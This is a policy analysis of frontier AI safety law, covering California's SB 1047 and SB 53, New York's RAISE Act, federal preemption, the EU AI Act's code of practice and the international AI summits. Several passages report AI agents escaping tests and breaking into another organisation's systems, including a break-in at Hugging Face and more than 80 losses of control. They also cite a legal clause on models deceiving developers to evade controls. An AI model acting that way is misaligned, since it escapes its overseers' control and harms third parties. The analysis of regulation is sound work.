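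Trump and the SAFE sponsors reacted to the same incidents within two months of each other, but Trump chose self-policing and the sponsors chose government evaluators, so the incidents did not determine the response. This fits the finding by Amenta and colleagues that a campaign's results depend on whether those in power see some benefit in helping it. The election did not change who held the White House, but it gave people who wanted binding rules control of the committees that write them.

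The best evidence of the advocates' own influence is a change in the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas. That month, Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, objected that similar language in the earlier draft made the whole proposal harmful on balance, although he thought it otherwise the best federal framework so far. The coalition made the same objection in September. Trahan's November version overrides only weaker state laws, a change in the direction the critics wanted. But the election also fell between the two versions, and Lieu, who was about to join the Democratic leadership, had said that he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further. Trahan may have been responding to the advocates, to her party's incoming leaders or to both.

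## Why have US states passed binding AI safety laws, and what was left out of them?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier AI companies disclose how they handle severe risks and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no such law. Democrats control all three states, so the bills didn't need Republican votes, and state bills don't need President Trump's signature. But California's law passed only after its author gave up the clauses that could have stopped a dangerous model, and New York's governor insisted on similar cuts. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, relying mainly on much older laws.

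### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported it, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from AI company employees warning of human extinction. The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, according to the same analysis, and got 48 votes in the Assembly (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

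AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduce the two texts, which differ as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive modified versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
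| Safety plan | Written before training, with tests and safeguards that meet a duty of reasonable care | A published account of how the company approaches catastrophic risk, which it must then follow |
| Unsafe release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No duty |
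| Liability | Attorney General can seek damages for violations | No new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and advisers who work on severe risks | Employees who work on severe risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

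Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore probably mattered less to his veto than what SB 1047 required of the companies above it.

Under SB 53, a company may release a model that outsiders consider dangerous, provided it has published the required documents and followed its own safety plan. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its published plan, which turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But this duty is weakened because the company writes the plan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also loosen its plan if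 it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Another gap is that the penalties apply only to large developers, although developers with revenue below $500 million must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. A new company with rich investors and few sales could train a very powerful model and pay no penalty for failing to report an accident.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the incident clause changed. SB 1047 covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that hundreds of agents attacking another company did not qualify. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception has several conditions, each of which a company's lawyers could dispute: the model must deceive its developer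 to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The penalties differ even more for expensive models. If the computing used to train a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

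### The expert working group

After the veto, Newsom appointed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its draft report appeared in March 2025 and became the basis of SB 53, according to JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The final report followed in June.

The committee appointed after the veto reported within nine months and its advice went into a bill, SB 53, though such a committee could easily have been a way to bury the subject. Comparing drafts suggests that the committee helped to strengthen the bill. In the spring of 2025 the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, after the committee's final report had recommended more transparency.

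One version of the bill required annual audits from 2030, but legislators then deleted them, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. Skye Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* reports that legislators had worked with the governor's office and major companies to address some of the industry's concerns. That bargaining probably explains more of what was left out than the working group's advice does. The advice is a poor explanation for the missing audits, since the group's report also supported outside assessment of risks.

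AI safety advocates took part in the compromise, accepting a law about disclosure after failing to get one about conduct. The official analysis in California Legislature's *SB 53* lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the bill's three sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it. This outcome is better than co-optation because the advocates gained a binding rule, but someone who regarded the release ban as the main demand of 2024 could fairly call it a defeat.

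### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. As passed, the act was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to report some dangerous behaviour before it had hurt anyone. Repeated offences could have cost developers up to $30 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*.

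Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53, removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. That office may prove more useful than a larger fine, because its staff will be responsible for reading what companies send. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet enforced its main duties.

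Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's amendments show the drawback of a blueprint, which is that a governor who wants to weaken a bill can point to a milder law in another state and say that companies need consistent rules.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 on one point, by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California had removed that requirement from its bill. The 2028 start gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to learn the work, but AI companies will probably release several generations of models before an auditor files the first compulsory report.

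### Company support and the return of the missing clauses

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI, both backed by OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The laws help create a supply of auditors, but they do not seem to require frontier AI companies to hire them, since on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to recommend how the state could require companies to have an independent assessment organisation on site (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

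The companies supported SB 53 partly because it was weaker than SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but said it was encouraged by SB 53, which dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and the release ban. SB 53 also required little new of the companies, since, according to its text, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Its main effect on them is to make it harder to stop publishing. Anthropic's position had changed less. It said in August 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047, by then amended, probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it openly supported SB 53 shortly before it passed.

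Some companies have also changed their positions, though perhaps only for tactical reasons. In 2024, OpenAI's opposition helped defeat outside assessment, among other measures, but two years later the company backed laws to encourage such assessment. Anthropic's draft for Congress would even let a judge halt a model, though only under a high threshold of harm. A stricter test of the industry's position would be a state bill that required audits and let an official stop a model.

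California may soon provide one. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from the officials and experts he had consulted. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they want the state to:

- set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and use
- have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
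- be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input

The first two revive and strengthen ideas from SB 1047, and the third goes beyond it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes Newsom's change of position to public alarm after the summer's incidents and notes that he is likely to run for president in 2028. As in Congress, the proposals predated the alarm. The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what becomes of them.

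Some of the industry still opposes the law. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, argued in 2025 that SB 53 would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. Agents have since broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, so loss of control is no longer hypothetical, although the mass deaths the law mentions still are. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could entrench the largest companies. The revenue threshold partly addresses that objection, but it also creates the gap in the penalties.

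California also has a financial reason for caution. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The state has unusual leverage over these companies because they are based there, but it would lose more than any other state if they left.

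### The dispute over federal preemption

Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Supporters argue that companies offer the same models throughout the country and shouldn't have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has called a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic". But Congress has no standard ready to replace the state laws it wants to remove, which weakens the argument.

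In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In November supporters tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general in objecting (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left preemption out of the bill.

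Trump then tried to block state AI safety laws without Congress, through a 2025 executive order (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He told the Justice Department in the order to challenge the laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether to override them, and Bonta opposed that inquiry too (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing one.

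These votes were among the biggest gains of AI safety advocacy in Washington, if preventing a loss counts as a gain. But the advocates share the credit with the attorneys general, who were particularly worried about children, and with governors of both parties, who wanted to keep their own powers.

In September 2026 Senate negotiators considered a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In exchange, it would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the federal government block unsafe models. An advocate could reasonably accept this trade, since none of the three state laws gives officials a general power to block a release. But a president who dislikes regulation might never use the federal power, and the state laws would no longer be in force.

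By late November the main House proposals had moved away from overriding state AI laws. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast, but Trahan's November revision sets only a federal minimum. Lieu is drafting another bill that would also set a minimum. Stricter state laws are therefore safer than they were a year ago, though Trump's administration can still challenge them in court.

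### Enforcement in California

Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies obey SB 53. Companies publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, but their incident reports are closed to public records requests. The state shares those reports with legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The public won't be able to count them until the Office of Emergency Services publishes its first summary in 2027. As of early December 2026, the state doesn't appear to have obtained a penalty under the law.

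California's main action against a frontier AI company so far relies on laws other than SB 53. Bonta began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, subpoenaed the company and sued it on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 might still play a part, but the state did not need it to sue.

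The older law's penalties are only $2,500 per violation, but it lets the state ask for an injunction, which might force OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions as well.

The state says OpenAI told it of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims. If that figure is right, it roughly indicates how much a broader reporting duty could reveal. It isn't public whether OpenAI reported any of these events under SB 53, or whether they met the law's definition.

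Campaigners can't enforce SB 53 themselves, because only the Attorney General may seek its penalties. In November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a danger to everyone.

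### New York City's hiring law

An earlier New York City law gives some idea of what can happen when companies judge for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain software for hiring or promotion decisions to commission a yearly audit of it for race and gender bias, publish the results, and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents as job seekers would. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices (about 3 per cent). The researchers considered these numbers surprisingly low because surveys suggested that such software was widespread.

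The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, which covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city defined this as relying on the software's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a human. Two employers could buy the same product and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. The city kept no central register, and employers did not have to declare that they were exempt. A missing audit could mean that an employer used no such software, had decided that the law didn't apply, or had hidden a bad result. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider couldn't tell whether an employer was obeying the law or evading it.

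The law also gave employers reasons to stay silent. Publishing an audit that showed bias could invite a discrimination claim, which might cost far more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. Nearly all the published audits showed less bias than usually raises suspicion of discrimination. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The city could act only on complaints, and the researchers knew of none.

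Enforcement remained weak after the study. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The city promised to enforce the law more actively, and DLA Piper warned its clients to expect more scrutiny in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

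SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It covers a few companies, most of them well known, and the size of a training run is harder to reinterpret than the weight a manager gives to a score. Its incident clause is closer to the New York City law, since the company is the first to decide whether an event showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state's first summary will contain only anonymised totals, so a low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred or that companies reported few of them.

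## What happened to safety demands while the EU's AI rules were being drafted?

The European Union's AI Act lets officials order a frontier AI model off the market, a power that Britain and the US states have not created by law. Drafting changed many of the demands that led to the Act. An expert group dropped the term "red lines" from its ethics guidelines in 2019, but versions of two of the four bans its members had proposed later became law. The Act included duties on general-purpose models even though three large member states resisted them, and a voluntary code settled much of what those duties mean in practice. The code's drafters kept biological weapons and loss of control on the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but removed large-scale discrimination.

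### The expert group's red lines

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked the 52 members for ethics guidelines, then policy recommendations. According to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, 23 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and lobby associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. The group also included ten consumer protection and civil rights organisations, and only four ethics experts.

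One of the ethicists was the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining what Europe should never do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

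The wording softened from one draft to the next. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* reports that a leaked early draft had a "Red Lines" section on uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The version published in December 2018, AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, called such uses "critical concerns" and noted that members disagreed about how worrying they were. The final guidelines of April 2019 did not contain the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Metzinger and Ursula Pachl, of the consumer organisation BEUC, blamed industry representatives. Pachl singled out the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

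The final text kept one general limit. If no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found, a system's development and use "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger (2019) acknowledged this limit in slides for the European Parliament but complained that the non-negotiable red lines were gone. The limit is weaker than a red line because developers decide whether their own systems have reached it.

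The group also cut a passage closer to the concerns of AI safety advocates. The December draft warned that an AI system able to design more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The final version mentioned such risks only in a footnote, which added that many members thought them unrealistic. The strongest opposition to this passage came from academics. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. EUobserver later reported that Floridi, like many of the EU's expert advisers, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. The ties don't show that money shaped his view, which was common among researchers at the time.

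### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant holding debates about ethics to delay or prevent binding law. In an op-ed republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages that were left out of the final version, agreed with both judgements in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

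There was some evidence of delay. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta point out that this gave companies more time without binding rules.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, defended it in her own name in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She argues that critics should not blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, since the Commission had asked for them. The members adopted the text by consensus, so no interest group could impose its views. Any member could have published a dissenting opinion, and none did. She adds that on the most disputed points, including long-term risks, members often did not split between industry and civil society.

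Her last point fits Dignum and Floridi's account. The argument from consensus is less convincing, because the consensus rule also stopped the ethicists from imposing a red line. The group could have voted if consensus failed, but industry representatives held half the seats and could have denied the ethicists a majority by voting together. The lack of dissenting opinions does not show that members were satisfied either, since Metzinger signed the text and then attacked it in a newspaper.

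The group's second report, in June 2019, went further, calling for a ban on mass scoring of individuals and limits on automated lethal weapons, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had an employee in the group. Its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* applauds the proposed ban but criticises the report for putting the rapid adoption of AI first.

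In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI legislation without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that they had to read about it in the press. Their article in Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". But they praised the White Paper's proposal for compulsory checks before high-risk AI products go on sale, the kind of binding rule that ethics washing is supposed to prevent.

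### Which red lines became law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It treats the four red lines that Metzinger described as follows:

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Banned if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated harm |
| Automatic identification by face | Police may not use live identification in public places, with exceptions |
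| AI in disguise | Allowed, but people must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

Parliament strengthened the law's bans during drafting. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's proposed bans covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live identification. Later versions added bans on some uses of emotion recognition, some predictive policing of individuals, some sorting of people by biometric data, and certain facial recognition databases. Groups such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now had campaigned on fundamental rights throughout. They probably deserve more credit for these additions than the expert group, which had already finished its work.

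The Act's bans have large exceptions, including its exemption for national security (DLA Piper, 2025). The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. If Metzinger expected ethics to replace legislation, he was wrong, but by early 2026 the bans had not visibly stopped any company.

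### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. For example, software that ranks job applicants would have to meet strict standards. This approach worked badly for models with thousands of possible uses, because their developers could leave compliance to the customers who adapted them. The Future of Life Institute urged legislators to cover such models. The member states' governments added a provision on general-purpose AI in 2022 but left its details for later. The European Parliament proposed duties for the models' developers in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the models famous.

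In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany had developers of their own to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators compromised the next month on two sets of binding duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also:

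- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce severe risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its preamble mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Five years earlier, the expert group had put a similar worry in a footnote. Rapid progress in AI may explain the change just as well as advocacy does, since legislators could by then try the models themselves.

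The three governments failed to keep binding duties out of the Act, but they got part of what they wanted because the Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice.

### What the code of practice asks

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and after three drafts, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The code creates no duties of its own. Companies that sign can use it to show that they obey the Act, and those that refuse have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

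The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*). The copyright chapter has five measures, including one on respecting website owners' refusals when collecting training data (EPRS, 2025). Most of what AI safety advocates wanted is in the third chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. A company must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

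The code is stricter than the Act on independent evaluation. The Act lets a company do its own testing. The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already judged acceptable or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, but it also reflects how few organisations can do this work.

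### How the list of risks changed

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the experts chaired four working groups from September 2024 and that nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia could comment. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI safety advocate, helped write the text as chair of the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

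The list of systemic risks was one of the most disputed parts. The first draft, in November 2024, named six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft of the code, in March 2025, companies had to assess only cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a list of other risks they could choose to consider. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament had passed. The final code keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires companies to follow a process to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights.

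Civil-society groups blamed unequal access for the weakening of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, said in a report that the largest technology companies had privileged access to the drafting (CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), the US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. In June 2025, the two organisations complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, about conflicts of interest (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

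The chairs had a reasonable defence. The Act provides for model providers to take part in drawing up the code, but only for civil society and others to "support the process". The drafters also needed to learn from providers about their models, and a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. On discrimination, the chairs could point to the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants, though they probably can't help someone build a biological weapon.

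This legal argument may explain the change in the list as well as lobbying does. The third draft followed Meta's complaint about the second, but that doesn't show that the complaint caused the change. If companies had controlled the text, they would also have had good reason to remove outside evaluation, which cost them more than a paragraph on discrimination, but it stayed in. Anyone who thinks AI safety advocates have too much influence could say that the advocates' priorities stayed compulsory while other people's became optional, much as happened at the British testing institute.

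### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to obey the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them until a year later. It can now demand documents and information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn, or fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

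A request for information is the mildest of these powers, but the company must answer, and the Commission can fine it for a false reply. Outsiders may not learn of a request unless the Commission or the company announces it. The Act's main gap is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the model.

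Businesses asked the Commission in 2025 to delay the whole Act. It refused at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It changed some dates and left others alone:

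| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent | None | December 2026 |

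The Commission justified the delays by saying that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The standards were in fact late, although businesses had wanted a delay anyway. The two new bans suggest that legislators were still willing to add restrictions where the harm was obvious and few companies would defend it.

The delay does not affect most of what AI safety advocates won, because their demands concern the models themselves. It matters more to campaigners against discrimination, who had already seen discrimination dropped from the code's compulsory list. An employer using AI to rank job applicants now has 16 more months before the high-risk duties apply. Providers of general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

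## Have international summits and treaty talks turned demands into rules?

By early December 2026, international talks had produced no binding rule against severe harm from frontier AI. Four AI summits produced a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and a set of company promises. California and the EU have since made parts of those promises compulsory. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have spent 13 years in a forum where any state can block a decision, and in November 2026 they got two more years of talks. Supporters of a landmine ban left the same forum in 1996 and had a treaty 14 months later, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, though they have published little about what they will do.

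### Four summits

Britain started the summit series in 2023 to deal with severe risks from frontier AI. Each later host changed the title and the subject:

| Summit | What the outcome document said about safety | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; governments should study the risks together | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No major AI power refused |
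| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ministers would work on common thresholds for severe risk | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China signed neither text |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | AI should be safe and trustworthy; most of the text concerned access, jobs and energy | About 60 countries, including China | The US and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Countries could share tools for trustworthy AI if they wished | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No major AI power refused |

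More than 100 civil-society groups and individuals called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity because it gave technology companies much more room than people AI was already harming. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, argues that organisations focused on severe AI risks already had money, press attention and friends in the industry, so the British government did not need to support them too. He would have preferred work on welfare decisions, credit scores and the treatment of workers who label data. But he saw some value in the companies' agreement to let governments test models before release, because it might mean that companies were no longer the only judges of their own products. China signed the main declaration but took no part in that agreement.

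The thresholds were the most promising idea for anyone who wanted rules. If governments had agreed in Seoul on a level of danger that no model should reach, they could later have written it into law. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech there, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but complained that the text contained too little on national security and global governance.

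Other international bodies also moved away from safety. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct that asked developers to test models for biological threats and self-replication. Its leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) attributes much of this change to President Trump. His new administration distrusted multilateral agreements, resented foreign regulation of American companies and suspected that "safety" was a cover for left-wing policy.

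As Kraus points out, France began planning its summit well before Trump was elected, so he can't be the whole explanation. The French government had also opposed strict duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned in 2023 that the Act "could kill Mistral". The government had its own reasons to hold a summit about investment, because it had Mistral to protect.

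The United States returned to supporting the summit text in New Delhi, but the text required nothing of it. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### What outlasted the summits

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a review of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report, with a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helped it survive changes of government. Ministers can cite it to support action, as Peter Kyle did when he renamed the British institute, but they can also ignore it.

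The network of testing institutes has also lasted. It began in late 2024 with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and Kenya, and several have tested models together. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after Britain and the United States had dropped it from their institutes' names. It cannot make companies do anything, but a small country can learn from it how to test models without having to develop all the expertise alone.

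Bias and misinformation fared worse. The British institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, large technology companies pledged to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the next conference.

One international agreement on AI is legally binding for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no threshold for dangerous models, and each state may choose how to apply it to private companies, an option the United States had pushed for. It therefore gives AI safety advocates little to enforce against frontier AI companies.

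### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The 20 included Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms as well as the best-known American ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to specify when a model's severe risks would become intolerable, how it would tell, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

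That last promise resembles the power to block a model, but the company decides whether to block its own model. The commitments had a deadline, but no penalty for breaking them and no outside body to judge compliance.

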